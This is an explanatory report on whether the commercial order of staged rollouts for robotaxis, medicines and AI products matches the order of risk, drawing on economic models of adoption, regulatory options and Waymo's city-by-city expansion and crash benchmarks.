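# Does the commercial order of AI rollout match the order of risk? Robotaxis, drugs and AI products compared

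## What staged deployment is and how its order can be compared with risk

Staged deployment means releasing a product to some places, uses or people before others, and deciding between stages whether to continue. Driverless taxis, new medicines and AI products all reach the public this way. The firm that makes the product usually has a large say in the order, and it usually has profit in mind. Its order doesn't necessarily run from the safer releases to the more dangerous ones. Few published studies compare the commercial order with the order of risk, so anyone comparing them usually has to use data collected for other purposes.

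The units of comparison are settings, where a setting is one combination of place, use and population in which a firm releases the product. For example, robotaxi service on the city streets of Phoenix, open to anyone with the app, is one setting, and service on the freeways around Phoenix is another. The expansion order is the sequence in which settings actually received the product, regardless of what the firm had announced. The risk order ranks the same settings from lowest to highest risk on a stated measure, and most of the difficulty in the comparison is in choosing that measure.

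### How products reach new settings

A robotaxi company typically maps and tests a city for months, then admits riders from a waiting list, then opens the app to everyone. A drug goes through trials on people, then to one national regulator after another, and regulators often approve it later for further indications, each a specific disease and patient group. An AI developer often releases a product first to a small group it selects, then to more users and countries, adding functions along the way.

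Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Alphabet, opens its robotaxi service in stages. Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) describes the same preparation for every new city, in which the company compares the car's driving with a proven baseline, adjusts the software to local peculiarities and validates the result. In Dallas, Waymo then admitted riders from its interest list in February 2026 and everyone else in August, according to its *From the road* (2026). By August, nearly 150,000 people had ridden, but driverless testing on the city's freeways had not begun.

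The order in which countries get a new drug depends largely on when companies apply for approval, and less on how quickly regulators review the application. *Review Times For New Drugs And Submission Delays* tracked 241 drugs that US or European regulators approved between 2014 and 2018. Companies sent 70 percent of them first to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Median review times across five regulators ranged only from 9.2 to 14.1 months, while the median delay before a company applied ranged from zero months in the United States to 18.5 in Australia.

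OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) announced a release that combined stages of every kind. The product, a section of the ChatGPT chatbot that can read a user's medical records, went first to a small group of early users. Nobody in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom could join, and the link to medical records worked only in the United States. Yet by OpenAI's count, more than 230 million people a week were already asking ordinary ChatGPT about health. ChatGPT is a general-purpose AI product, meaning that people can use it for many purposes the developer did not select. It can be hard to say when a setting "received" such a product, because people may be using it there well before a staged release begins.

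Two related practices have similar names. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (2023) describes phased release, in which a software company sends an update to a small percentage of users and then to larger percentages. Apple's App Store does this over seven days. If the company picks the first users at random, they resemble all the others, and the order contains no information about risk. OpenAI also released its GPT-2 language model in stages in 2019, but each stage was a larger version of the model. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) reports that a version with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) came out in February and one with 774 million in August. The order ran from weaker to stronger models and did not rank places, uses or people.

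### What decides who goes first

Revenue is the best documented motive. *The Impact of Price Regulation on the Launch Delay of New Drugs* (Danzon, Wang and Wang, 2005) covers 85 new drugs in 25 countries in the 1990s. Only 55 percent of the possible launches happened. The United States got 73 of the drugs and Japan got 13. Countries with lower expected prices or smaller markets got fewer drugs and got them later. A low price in one country can also reduce revenue in others, because traders can resell drugs they bought cheaply there and governments consider foreign prices when setting their own. A company may therefore delay a launch in France to protect its revenue in Britain and Italy. These reasons for delay don't depend on the drug's risk to patients.

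In the more recent drug data, higher launch prices and larger markets were also associated with earlier applications to regulators, although the study's design cannot establish causation. But companies also submitted drugs with moderate or high added benefit about six months earlier, on average, than drugs with little added benefit, so commercial order and patients' interests can overlap.

A robotaxi company earns its revenue from riders. Waymo's *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026) says the company draws its service areas around "the places you actually need to go and want to go." Other people tend to be walking and cycling in those places, so seeking revenue may well lead a company to deploy where a fault would endanger more bystanders.

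Technical readiness has the opposite effect. Gizmodo noted that robotaxi firms historically kept to cities without winters, and Waymo (2025) described months of work on snow and ice on closed courses, in simulation and on the streets of Detroit, Denver and Washington. Ice that makes a driverless car work badly also makes it crash, so a firm that waits until its product works will tend to start where harm per ride is low. But readiness matches risk less closely than it seems to, because human drivers crash on ice too. A car that is mediocre in snow could still be safer than they are, in which case waiting to deploy it would mean more crashes.

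Ease of permission is harder to classify. When Waymo named five new cities for driverless testing in November 2025, all five were in Texas and Florida. *Waymo's next five cities are all in red states*, an article in the technology newsletter Understanding AI, attributed this partly to favourable state law, since Boston, New York and Washington offered no clear legal path. It also cited engineering, because Waymo had just become ready to carry riders on freeways, and a taxi that avoided them would be of little use in Dallas or Houston. Waymo's co-chief executive described the same legal constraint in *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal. Some cities take months from mapping to paid rides, and places without robotaxi rules take much longer. Permission will push the expansion order towards the risk order where a regulator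 demands safety evidence for each setting, but not where a legislature has simply never passed a law, because that inaction is unrelated to how dangerous the streets are.

Liability should encourage firms to start in low-risk settings, where they expect to pay for fewer injuries. But this incentive covers only the harm a firm will pay for, and economists have formally modelled the gap between that and the harm it causes. If victims cannot trace an injury to the product, or have no legal claim, a firm may expect to pay little even in a dangerous setting.

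Competition mostly affects timing. OpenAI's health product joined what Fortune (2026) called a "fast-moving race" to be the first place consumers take their health questions, and a firm in a race enters the setting its rivals are about to enter, whether or not it is safe. Competition also affects what firms say about staging. Ars Technica's *Waymo doubles spending on lobbying in robotaxi battle with Uber* (2026) reported that Waymo wants a faster legal route to driverless service, while Uber argues for a staggered rollout with robotaxis working alongside human drivers. Uber's proposal may be good policy, but Uber has a commercial interest in it because its business relies on human drivers.

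Publicity also influences where firms launch and whom they serve first. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, called Las Vegas the ideal place for its debut, and The Robot Report cited the city's 40 million annual visitors as part of the appeal. Tesla gave its first robotaxi rides in Austin to selected fans, according to The Japan Times. Fans are forgiving, which helps the firm, but choosing them as riders did not make the rides safer for pedestrians. Fear of bad publicity, however, gives firms a reason to limit risk, much as liability does, and it may be more effective for harms that make the news.

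Commercial and safety motives sometimes favor the same order. *From Siloed Algorithms to Compliance-First Agentic Platforms* (2026), a plan for introducing AI in hospitals, recommends starting with documentation or scheduling because these usually combine visible value with lower clinical risk. Under the plan, help with triage (deciding which patients need care first) can follow once the system has proved itself. A hospital that followed the plan purely to save money would still introduce AI in a cautious order. The plan is a proposal, though, so it doesn't show whether hospitals behave this way.

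### Why the risk order depends on the measure

The EU AI Act's *Article 3 Definitions* (2024) describe risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, but do not specify whether to measure that probability per use or across all uses. Harm per use is the rate at which a ride, a dose or a conversation causes harm. Total harm is that rate multiplied by the number of uses. A setting with a low rate and a very large number of users can therefore produce more injuries than a dangerous one with few users.

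Both measures count harm that would have happened anyway. Added risk excludes it by subtracting the harm that would occur without the product from the harm that occurs with it in the same setting. A good product should have a negative added risk.

Settings A and B are invented. In A, people suffer 10 harms per million uses without the product and 5 with it. In B, they suffer 2 without it and 3 with it. A has one million uses a year and B has ten million, with or without the product.

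| Measure | Setting A | Setting B | Lower risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm per million uses, with the product | 5 | 3 | B |
| Total harm per year, with the product | 5 | 30 | A |
| Added risk per million uses | −5 | +1 | A |
| Total added risk per year | −5 | +10 | A |

A is the more dangerous place to use the product, but the product increases harm only in B. A firm that started in B because a smaller share of uses there end in harm would sound cautious, but its order would match risk on the first measure and be backwards on the others. Each year it kept the product out of A, five harms would occur that the product could have prevented. *Balancing Risk and Reward* makes the general point about software that slow release limits the damage from faults but also delays the benefits. The total-harm row depends entirely on the invented volumes. If they were swapped, A would produce 50 harms a year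 and B would produce 3.

Added risk is the most important measure for deciding whether a product should be in a setting at all, but it is the hardest to obtain because it requires knowing what would have happened without the product. Drug trials have control groups, and robotaxi researchers can use the crash rates of human drivers. When a person asks a chatbot about chest pain, the alternative might have been a doctor, a web search or doing nothing, and usually nobody records which. Products also create new uses, which changes the baseline. For example, a robotaxi trip that replaces a drive has a different baseline from one that replaces an evening at home.

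Reversibility matters for all of these. Staging protects people by letting a firm learn from small, early harms and stop, which helps little if those harms are permanent or spread. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sorts AI risks by urgency and potential consequences. For urgent risks whose consequences would be widespread and hard to undo, it calls for assessment before deployment and readiness to intervene afterwards. Some products are also easier to change or withdraw than others. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends starting with selected customers who use a model through the developer's own servers, because the developer can then update or withdraw every copy. The developer can no longer do this once outsiders have downloaded the model.

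Finally, it may matter whether the people harmed chose to take part. In January 2026, US regulators began investigating a case in which a Waymo car struck a child at low speed near a school in Santa Monica. Unlike a Waymo passenger, the child had not chosen to take part. Two settings with equal injury rates can rank differently if the people injured are riders in one and bystanders in the other.

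Article 7 of the EU AI Act sets out the criteria the European Commission must weigh before adding a use to the Act's list of high-risk systems. They include how widely the system is used, how severe the harm could be and how many people it could reach, whether those affected can opt out, how easily the outcome can be reversed, and how large the benefits are. The article assigns no weights to these criteria, so two officials could apply it faithfully to the same ten uses and rank their risks differently. Anyone who claims that a rollout "went from safe to risky" therefore needs to say how they measured risk.

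A risk ranking also needs a date. A firm chooses its next setting based on what it knows at the time, but researchers usually measure harm later, after the product has changed. If the software improves each year, the last settings will show low harm partly because the software was better by then.

### Measuring the match with Kendall's tau

Once there are two orders, Kendall's tau gives a single number for how well they agree. Take every possible pair of settings. If the one that opened earlier is also the one with lower risk, the pair agrees; if it has higher risk, the pair disagrees. With C agreeing pairs, D disagreeing pairs and n settings,

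τ = (C − D) / [n(n − 1) / 2]

The denominator is the total number of pairs. Identical orders give 1, exactly reversed orders give −1, and values near 0 mean that knowing one order barely helps predict the other.

Suppose a robotaxi firm opens a city's centre first, then a suburb, the airport and the ring road, and that harm per million rides is 2, 1, 4 and 8 respectively. Four settings make six pairs. The centre opened before the suburb although it is riskier, so that pair disagrees with the order of risk, while the other five agree. Tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67.

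A score of 0.67 indicates fairly good agreement but is weak evidence, because four settings can open in only 24 different orders and four of those score 0.67 or better. A firm that chose its launch order at random would do that well one time in six and would get a perfect score one time in 24. Ties reduce the information further. Waymo began admitting public riders in Denver, San Diego and Tampa on the same day, so the three pairs among those cities have no order to compare. The simple formula counts these pairs as neither agreeing nor disagreeing.

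Tau also uses only ranks, so it ignores the size of the gaps. It stays at 0.67 whether the harm rate in the centre is 1.1, 2 or 3.9. At 1.1 the firm's mistake is trivial, but at 3.9 the firm has started in a place nearly four times as dangerous as the suburb.

Tau also doesn't depend on how many people each stage exposes before anyone learns from it. Suppose a harm occurs 5 times per million uses, independently each time. A first stage of 100,000 uses would produce half a case on average, and the chance of seeing none is about 61 percent. The firm would need roughly 600,000 uses for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case, and many more to tell a rate of 5 from a rate of 10. A first stage of ten million uses would be enough to tell them apart, but about fifty harms would occur during it. A rollout in perfect order can therefore still go wrong if its stages are too small to reveal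 the harm, or so large that the harm is done before the firm decides whether to expand.

Finally, tau does not measure speed. In the summer of 2025 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told investors that the company's robotaxis would probably be available to half the US population by the end of the year. More than eight years after its first test service in Phoenix, Waymo covered areas with about 3 percent of the population, according to The Japan Times's figures. If both companies opened the same cities in the same order, they would have the same tau, however fast each expanded. But if a type of harm takes six months to come to light and a new city opens every week, the order gives hardly any protection.

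This leaves three questions. Does the expansion order match the risk order, on an openly stated measure? Where it doesn't, which of the commercial motives, or what else, caused the mismatch? And when a regulator or developer imposes an order, does that reduce harm to people? Answering one question doesn't settle the others. A poor match would not by itself justify a rule, since a rule also delays the product in places like setting A, and a rollout that follows the risk order could still move too fast for anyone to learn from it.

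## Economic models of which uses firms adopt first

A firm that expects to pay for only part of the harm its product causes will tend to release the product too early. It may also make the separate mistake of releasing it in the wrong places first. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) presents a model that can separate these two mistakes. In the model, many sectors of an economy can switch to the same new technology at different times. Acemoglu and Lensman had generative AI in mind, but the mathematics would apply to any technology with the same features. The sectors correspond to settings, and the order in which they switch is the expansion order.

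### One technology, many sectors and a possible disaster

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, every sector starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one whose quality grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, an event they call a disaster. If that happens, every sector using the new technology suffers damage and switches back if it can. Some sectors can't switch back. Their example is schools, which may be unable to get rid of chatbots even after it becomes clear that students are learning less.

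In the model, damages are a multiple of the technology's quality. With the parameters used, this equals a multiple of the sector's output, so a damage of 3 means that the yearly harm is worth three times what the sector produces. Because quality keeps growing, a disaster does more harm the later it comes. The sector's social damages are the whole harm, but a firm deciding whether to switch counts only its private damages, which are smaller. For example, disinformation made with AI could be disastrous for a democracy and still be profitable for the social media company that spreads it.

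Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but people become more confident that none is as time passes without one. In the paper's numerical example, the initial probability that a disaster is coming is 20 percent, and if one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. By Bayes' rule, the probability falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster and about 3 percent after 40. A sector that waits loses some output but is less likely to be stuck with a harmful technology.

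To find the best timing, Acemoglu and Lensman imagine a planner who counts all social damages. The planner switches a sector once the extra output from switching exceeds the expected loss from being stuck. Solving that condition for damages gives a threshold, L:

L = α + (ρ − g_N) × [ (α − e^(−q)) / (μλη) − e^(−q) / (ρ − g_O) ]

The symbols have these meanings:

- α is how well the new technology suits the sector, with 1 as the standard value.
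- q is the logarithm of the ratio of new to old quality, so e^(−q) is old quality divided by new, and α − e^(−q) is the immediate gain from switching.
- μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it arrives if so, and η is the chance that the sector is then stuck. Their product, μλη, is the yearly risk of being caught.
- ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, and g_N and g_O are the growth rates of the new and old technologies. Dividing by ρ − g_O turns the old technology's growing output, which a stuck sector loses, into a single present value. Multiplying by ρ − g_N turns the result back into a yearly damage.

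In the numerical example, L rises over time because the new technology improves relative to the old one (q grows) and the fear of disaster fades (μ falls). The planner switches a sector to the new technology when L exceeds the sector's social damages, so sectors with the lowest social damages switch first. Firms face the same L but switch when it exceeds the private damages, so they adopt in order of private damages instead.

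Acemoglu and Lensman note that if the sectors with the highest social damages have the lowest private damages, the technology spreads in "exactly the opposite of the optimal order". Kendall's tau between the expansion order and the order of social damages would then be −1.

### A three-sector example

Acemoglu and Lensman did not give a numerical example of a reversed case, but one is easy to calculate from their formula. The example below uses their parameters: a discount rate of 4 percent, growth of 2 percent for the old technology and 2.6 percent for the new, and a 50 percent chance of being stuck. The two technologies are equally good in year 0. The damages are invented, but the social damages are within the paper's range of one to five.

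| Sector | Social damages | Private damages | Planner switches | Firm switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-damage | 1.5 | 1.4 | year 24 | year 23 |
| Middle | 3 | 1.2 | year 35 | year 21 |
| High-damage | 4.5 | 1.05 | year 41 | year 19 |

The firm in the high-damage sector adopts first, in year 19, when the new technology is about 12 percent better than the old one and the probability of a disaster is still about 9 percent. The planner would wait about another 22 years in that sector, until the technology is 28 percent better and the probability is 3 percent. In the low-damage sector, where the firm pays for nearly all the harm, it adopts only about a year earlier than the planner would.

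Acemoglu and Lensman got their 20 percent by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, and they assumed the range of damages, so the dates shouldn't be read as forecasts. The comparison between sectors, however, holds for other numbers too.

Firms can also adopt in the right order but much too early. In the paper's illustration, private damages are the square root of social damages, so the two rise together. If we apply that rule to these three sectors, firms switch in about years 21, 27 and 30. The order is exactly right (tau = 1), but the high-damage sector switches nearly 12 years too soon.

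Faster technical progress makes the reversed case worse. With the paper's higher growth rate of 3.8 percent, the planner would switch the three sectors in about years 28, 48 and 57, later than before. Acemoglu and Lensman explain that a technology that improves faster would also do more damage if people were stuck with it, and that a short delay gives up little when the long-run gains are so large. But the firm in the high-damage sector now switches in about year 12 instead of year 19, because the extra output outweighs the small share of the harm it bears.

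That result depends on damages growing with quality. Acemoglu and Lensman's *Online Appendix* (2024) also solves a version in which damages stay fixed as the technology improves. In that version, faster growth makes earlier adoption optimal, and the planner adopts much sooner in general. Which version is more realistic probably varies by product. A better image generator makes more convincing forgeries, but a better driverless car should crash less.

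### When the best order is not the risk order

In the example, the planner's order matches the risk order if risk means the social damages from a disaster, but only because the three sectors are alike in every other respect. In the appendix, the sectors can also differ in how well the technology suits them and how easily they can reverse adoption, and each then has its own threshold.

If the middle sector had a 10 percent chance of being stuck instead of 50 percent, the planner would switch it in about year 16, before the low-damage sector in year 24. If the chance stayed at 50 percent but the technology suited the middle sector 20 percent better than the others, the planner would switch it in about year 22. In both cases, the planner has good reason to switch a riskier sector before a safer one.

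The model also leaves out any harm done by the old technology, which a measure of added risk would subtract from the harm done by the new one. Where the old technology is dangerous, as human driving is, the planner should switch earlier than the model's damages alone would suggest. An expansion order that differs from a ranking by harm may therefore be sensible, and an observer would need to know the benefits and how easily each use can be withdrawn before calling it a mistake.

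### How much of the harm firms pay for

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives a reason to expect firms in general to pay too little for the harm they do. It describes companies that deploy AI agents and decide how much to spend on checking their work. That spending depends on how much of the risk the company bears through insurance, lawsuits, disclosure rules or loss of reputation, and it falls to the lowest feasible level as that exposure approaches zero. This argument implies too much deployment overall, but it implies a reversed order only if the exposure is lowest where the harm is greatest.

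Firms can be very cautious when they bear large losses themselves. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, modelled a firm that chooses how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on cybersecurity. Wider deployment gives attackers more ways in and makes a breach more costly. More capable AI is more productive, but Choi assumes that firms also give it access to more data and more authority to act, so a breach does more damage. In the model, when potential losses are high, better AI can lead a firm to deploy less of it.

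Solving Choi's profit equation with invented values illustrates the effect. A firm with an organisational readiness of 5 and a loss parameter of 4, in the model's arbitrary units, cuts its deployment from 3 to 2 as the AI's capability rises from 1 to 4. Its deployment returns to 3 only when capability reaches 9. With the same readiness and a capability of 4, a firm with a loss parameter of 1 would deploy 6, three times as much as the first firm. If these were two sectors, the commercial incentive would favour the one where a breach does less damage.

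Choi's result no longer holds if firms limit what the AI can reach, because capability then doesn't increase the damage. The result also counts only the firm's own losses. Choi found that when breaches also hurt outsiders, society would want caution in more situations than the firm would. Still, the model is a useful counterexample to the idea that the commercial order of rollout must conflict with safety. A hospital that would suffer large losses from leaked records has its own reasons to use AI in the canteen before the records office.

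### Why a uniform tax delays adoption but cannot reorder it

Taxing every sector equally for using the new technology can slow adoption, but Acemoglu and Lensman proved that no such tax can change the order in which sectors adopt if they differ only in their damages. The tax reduces each firm's gain by the same amount, so the firm with the lowest private damages is still the first to find switching worthwhile.

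In the three-sector example, a 5 percent tax on output made with the new technology would delay the high-damage sector's switch from year 19 to about year 24. The middle sector would switch in about year 26 and the low-damage sector in about year 28. The sectors would still switch in the same wrong order, and the low-damage sector would switch about four years later than it should. A heavier tax would protect people better in the high-damage sector but cost more in the low-damage one.

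In a reversed economy, the best uniform tax is high enough to stop every sector from switching until switching makes sense for the average sector, and then low enough to let them all switch. In the appendix's calculation, all three sectors switch at once in about year 35. The low-damage sector loses 11 years of benefits, and the high-damage sector still starts 6 years early.

A tax that differs by sector can reproduce the planner's choices exactly. Acemoglu and Lensman set it equal to the expected harm that the firm ignores:

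tax = μλη × (social damages − private damages) × Q_N / (ρ − g_N)

Q_N is the quality of the new technology, which here equals the sector's output when it uses that technology. In year 19 the tax would be about 1.6 percent of that output in the low-damage sector, 28 percent in the middle sector and 54 percent in the high-damage sector. The rates would fall as years passed without a disaster. The tax also rises with η, since a mistake does more harm where people can't undo it.

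Acemoglu and Lensman also analyze a simpler policy, which they call a regulatory sandbox, though in law that term usually means a supervised trial under relaxed rules. Under their policy, sectors with social damages below a chosen threshold may switch whenever they like, and the others must wait until a set date. They proved that if firms in every sector pay for less than the full harm they cause, some combination of threshold and date works better than leaving firms alone.

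In the example, a sandbox could free only the low-damage sector, which would switch in year 23. The best single date for releasing the other two sectors is about year 39, which makes the middle sector three to four years late and the high-damage sector about three years early. These dates are much closer to the planner's than those under the best uniform tax. Separate release dates for the middle and high-damage sectors would match the planner's dates for both. The unrestricted low-damage firm would still switch one year early, unless the regulator set a date for that sector too.

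Liability might also reorder adoption, because firms that do more harm owe more. Suppose courts made each firm pay 12 percent of the social damages it would otherwise escape. Private damages in the three sectors would become about 1.41, 1.42 and 1.46, which is the correct order. But all three firms would switch within a few months of each other, around years 23 and 24, so the high-damage sector would still adopt more than 17 years too early. In this example, correcting the timing takes far more liability than correcting the order.

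In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans (2024) found that liability and other measures applied after harm occurs outperform advance restrictions in many of the situations he modelled. His model concerns which lines of research to fund, so it supports liability only indirectly here. Acemoglu and Lensman leave payments after a disaster out of their analysis, partly because they doubt that governments would impose them. By the time governments could do so, every firm able to stop using the technology would already have stopped. Liability is also weakest for harms like disinformation, where no single victim can show a loss and private damages are likely to be lowest.

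### What the regulator has to know

To use any remedy that changes the order, the regulator needs information about social damages. Sector-specific taxes require the most, because the regulator must know the gap between social and private damages in each sector. For a sandbox, the regulator must roughly divide sectors into more and less harmful ones and choose a sensible date. If the regulator leaves the high-damage sector unrestricted by mistake, that sector still starts in year 19, and the rule delays only sectors where delay brings less benefit.

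Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge this but think it is reasonable to assume some knowledge. They cite the list of high-risk uses in the EU AI Act, which was still a proposal when they wrote. The existence of that list doesn't show that it is accurate. A regulator could probably tell that an error in running a power station matters more than an error in suggesting films. It would find it harder to rank tutoring, hiring and companionship, where a ranking would be most useful.

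Regulators may also disagree with developers about the risk. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) studied a developer who is more optimistic about harm than the rest of society and whose exact beliefs the regulator cannot observe. A tax on harm then fails even if the regulator sets it at the full social cost, because an optimistic developer does not expect to pay much. Guerreiro and his colleagues propose a two-stage rule that works without the regulator knowing what the developer believes. The regulator first decides whether the developer may release the product to everyone or must test it on a limited group. After a test, the regulator decides between wider release and withdrawal.

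### When deployment itself teaches

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn about the danger at the same speed whether every sector has adopted the technology or none has. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this simplification on the grounds that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. The assumption seems wrong for other harms, such as the effects of a social media feed on teenagers, which nobody could have learned about without teenagers using it.

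Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changed the assumption. In his two-period model, if AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it. Wider adoption therefore brings more information, which generally favours moving faster. Gans uses the term "lab learning" for the alternative, in which evidence arrives without adoption.

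The effect depends on whether adoption can be reversed. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 per period and has a 35 percent chance of being harmful, in which case it does damage of 3. The second period counts for 90 percent as much as the first. The expected harm of 1.05 slightly exceeds the benefit, so a planner who couldn't learn anything would not adopt. If adoption is reversible, the planner should adopt fully, accept a small expected loss and stop if harm appears. If it is irreversible, the planner should adopt in about 46 percent of the economy and then decide about the rest.

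For a planner who begins slightly more optimistic, learning has the opposite effect on irreversible adoption. At a 30 percent chance of harm, a planner who couldn't learn would adopt everywhere. One who could learn would start with about 59 percent and wait for evidence before expanding. These percentages are calculated directly from the payoffs in Gans's model, because his January 2024 draft has an algebraic error in the solved formula for this case. The error doesn't change his general conclusion, which the abstract of the 2025 journal version repeats.

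In the model by Guerreiro and his colleagues, people also learn from use, but they may learn nearly as much from a small test as from a large one. The chance of getting useful information is (n/k)^a, where n is the number of testers, k is the number that would guarantee an answer and a is a number below 1. If a is 0.5, a quarter of the required testers gives a 50 percent chance. As a approaches zero, even a tiny test is almost certain to be informative. They cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as an example of a limited release meant to reveal risks.

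Neither model can rank settings. Gans's model has a single adoption rate, and in the other model all households are identical, so it makes no difference who tests first. But the idea that use brings information still helps determine the best order. If the same fault appears equally often everywhere and differs only in how much harm it does, starting in the low-damage setting is clearly right, because it teaches the same thing and does less harm. If the fault doesn't occur in the low-damage setting, starting there teaches nothing about it. For example, years of people using a chatbot for recipes might not reveal whether it gets drug doses wrong.

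A small, closely watched trial in a dangerous setting may therefore be more useful than a large release in a safe one. Acemoglu and Lensman leave experiments in a few sectors to future work, and say early adoption might either increase the risk or help people learn to use the technology safely. Working out when the risk order is still best would require a model that includes many different sectors and learning from use.

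### Speed limits

Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo, also economists at MIT, asked what a regulator should do when it doesn't know how firms learn. In their 2024 paper, *Robust Technology Regulation*, a developer privately learns more about a technology while developing it, and prefers to develop it further than society would. The regulator looks for the rule with the best guaranteed result, whatever the developer may be learning.

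In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the best rule combines a fixed fee for taking part, no extra tax on further development, and a hard limit on how far development can go. Without an extra tax, the developer responds fully to bad news and stops when the news is bad enough. The hard limit stops a developer who sees no bad news, grows slightly more optimistic and would otherwise keep going when society would prefer to stop. An ordinary tax that rises steadily with development can do extremely badly here. Koh and Sanguanmoo compare their rule to a regulatory sandbox, but their rule limits the amount of development, whereas Acemoglu and Lensman's sandbox restricts particular sectors.

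Koh and Sanguanmoo's later model, in *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), includes two ways of learning about a technology's effects. People learn by doing, as wider use reveals effects, and by waiting, as effects take time to appear or researchers study them. Learning by doing risks spreading a dangerous technology that nobody can later scale back, while learning by waiting delays the benefits. The two can also interact, since a side effect may appear only after many people have used a product for a long time.

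Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit, which caps how much the technology can expand in each period. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, and revises it as evidence arrives. Firms may go more slowly. Koh and Sanguanmoo proved that this rule gives the best guaranteed result across all the ways a firm might learn and all the preferences their model allows. Intuitively, a firm stays below the cap to keep the option of avoiding bad news later, and society benefits from that caution too. When the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the speed limit is also the only such rule that the regulator would never have reason to abandon partway through.

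A speed limit of this kind doesn't determine which uses come first, because the model represents the technology's scale as a single number. Suppose a regulator allows an AI product a million users in its first year and, if no serious harm appears, five million in the second. The firm would comply whether its first million users were planning holidays or in psychiatric crisis. A regulator could set a separate limit for each setting, but Koh and Sanguanmoo's proofs don't cover that case, and the regulator would again need to know which settings are more dangerous. A speed limit still gives some protection when nobody knows the risk order, because it restricts how many people any mistake can reach before the next decision.

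### Possible mismatches and common ones

The models show that the order of rollout can differ from the order of risk even when firms are neither malicious nor ignorant. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, every firm knows the probability of disaster and calculates correctly, and the most damaging sector can still adopt the technology first. The models also imply that the place to look for a mismatch is where the people harmed cannot make the firm pay.

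Acemoglu and Lensman did not estimate private and social damages for any real sector, and they describe the uncertainty about their parameters as huge, so their work can't establish how often the order is reversed. The reversal in the three-sector example comes entirely from the private damages, which are invented. Changing them from 1.4, 1.2 and 1.05 to 1.05, 1.2 and 1.4 would put the sectors in the right order, and no theorem establishes which set is more realistic.

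Real firms also differ from those in the model in ways that affect the order of adoption. In the model, a separate firm in each sector decides when to adopt, whereas a robotaxi company or drug maker chooses among many settings and can apply what it learns in one to the next. Such a company can also lose its business in every city after a scandal in one, which would make its private damages higher than the court award alone. And a city may come late in a rollout because of its snow or its state's laws, so even a perfectly reversed order in real data would not prove that unpaid damages were the cause.

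## Robotaxis: the order of cities compared with crash rates

Robotaxis are well suited to comparing the order of expansion with the order of risk, because each city has an opening date and police there already record human drivers' crashes. But the comparison also needs mileage. US robotaxi companies must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, but not how far they drive. Only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that US insurers fund. Researchers can therefore rank Waymo's cities by risk, but the evidence on Cruise and Tesla, which expanded in different orders, is much thinner.

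### Waymo's cities and its stated reasons

Waymo chose Phoenix after its staff spent weeks visiting possible sites. Chris Ludwick, who took part, explained the choice in Tech Brew's *Why some robotaxi companies are looking for their Goldilocks cities* (2022). Phoenix had fast, wide boulevards, which are hard for a driverless car, but far fewer pedestrians and cyclists than older cities. It also had friendly regulators, a growing population and no snow. A Waymo manager told AZ Big Media that the suburbs were like the empty car park where people learn to drive. Waymo opened the service to everyone in October 2020. Axios reported that it covered about 50 square miles at first and later 315.

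San Francisco came second. Waymo employees began taking driverless rides there in March 2022 (Waymo, *Taking our next step in the City by the Bay*, 2022), and members of the public joined late that year. Waymo received the last permit it needed to charge the public for rides in August 2023 (Waymo, 2023) and dropped the waiting list in June 2024 (Waymo, 2024). The company told Tech Brew (2023) that it chose the city to tackle "some of the harder problems first" and because it was a lucrative market for ride-hailing.

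Waymo was even more open about money when it chose Los Angeles. Waymo (2022) called the city the third-largest ride-hailing market in the United States, worth an estimated $2 billion that year, or as much as a dozen smaller markets combined. The company also said its experience had prepared it for the city's complex driving. It scheduled the first public rides for 14 March 2024 (Waymo, 2024) and let anyone in the city ride from that November (Waymo, 2024).

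Austin and Atlanta followed in 2025, and Miami early in 2026. In February 2026 Waymo made its first simultaneous launch, in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando, according to its *Ready to Ride* (2026). By July, Quartz (2026) listed Nashville as a Waymo city. Denver, San Diego and Tampa brought the total to 14 cities in September.

The stages have also become shorter. San Francisco had a waiting list for about a year and a half, and Los Angeles had one for eight months. Waymo opened San Diego and Tampa to everyone on 14 October 2026, at most six weeks after admitting the first public riders there.

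### How researchers build a human benchmark

A raw count of crashes would make robotaxis look worse than they are, because companies must report bumps that a human driver would not report to the police. A human benchmark is the crash rate of human drivers in the same area, adjusted to make the comparison fairer. Waymo's researchers start with state records of police-reported crashes and miles driven in the counties where the company operates. They include only passenger vehicles on the types of road Waymo's robotaxis use, and leave out freeways.

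They then count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles, which is the rate to compare with a robotaxi's. Using one crash per 200 miles as the human rate would make a robotaxi that crashed exactly as often as people do look twice as dangerous.

NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of crashes with injuries are never reported to police, so Waymo's researchers raise the injury crash rate for human drivers to compensate. They don't adjust the human rates for serious injuries or for crashes in which an airbag opens.

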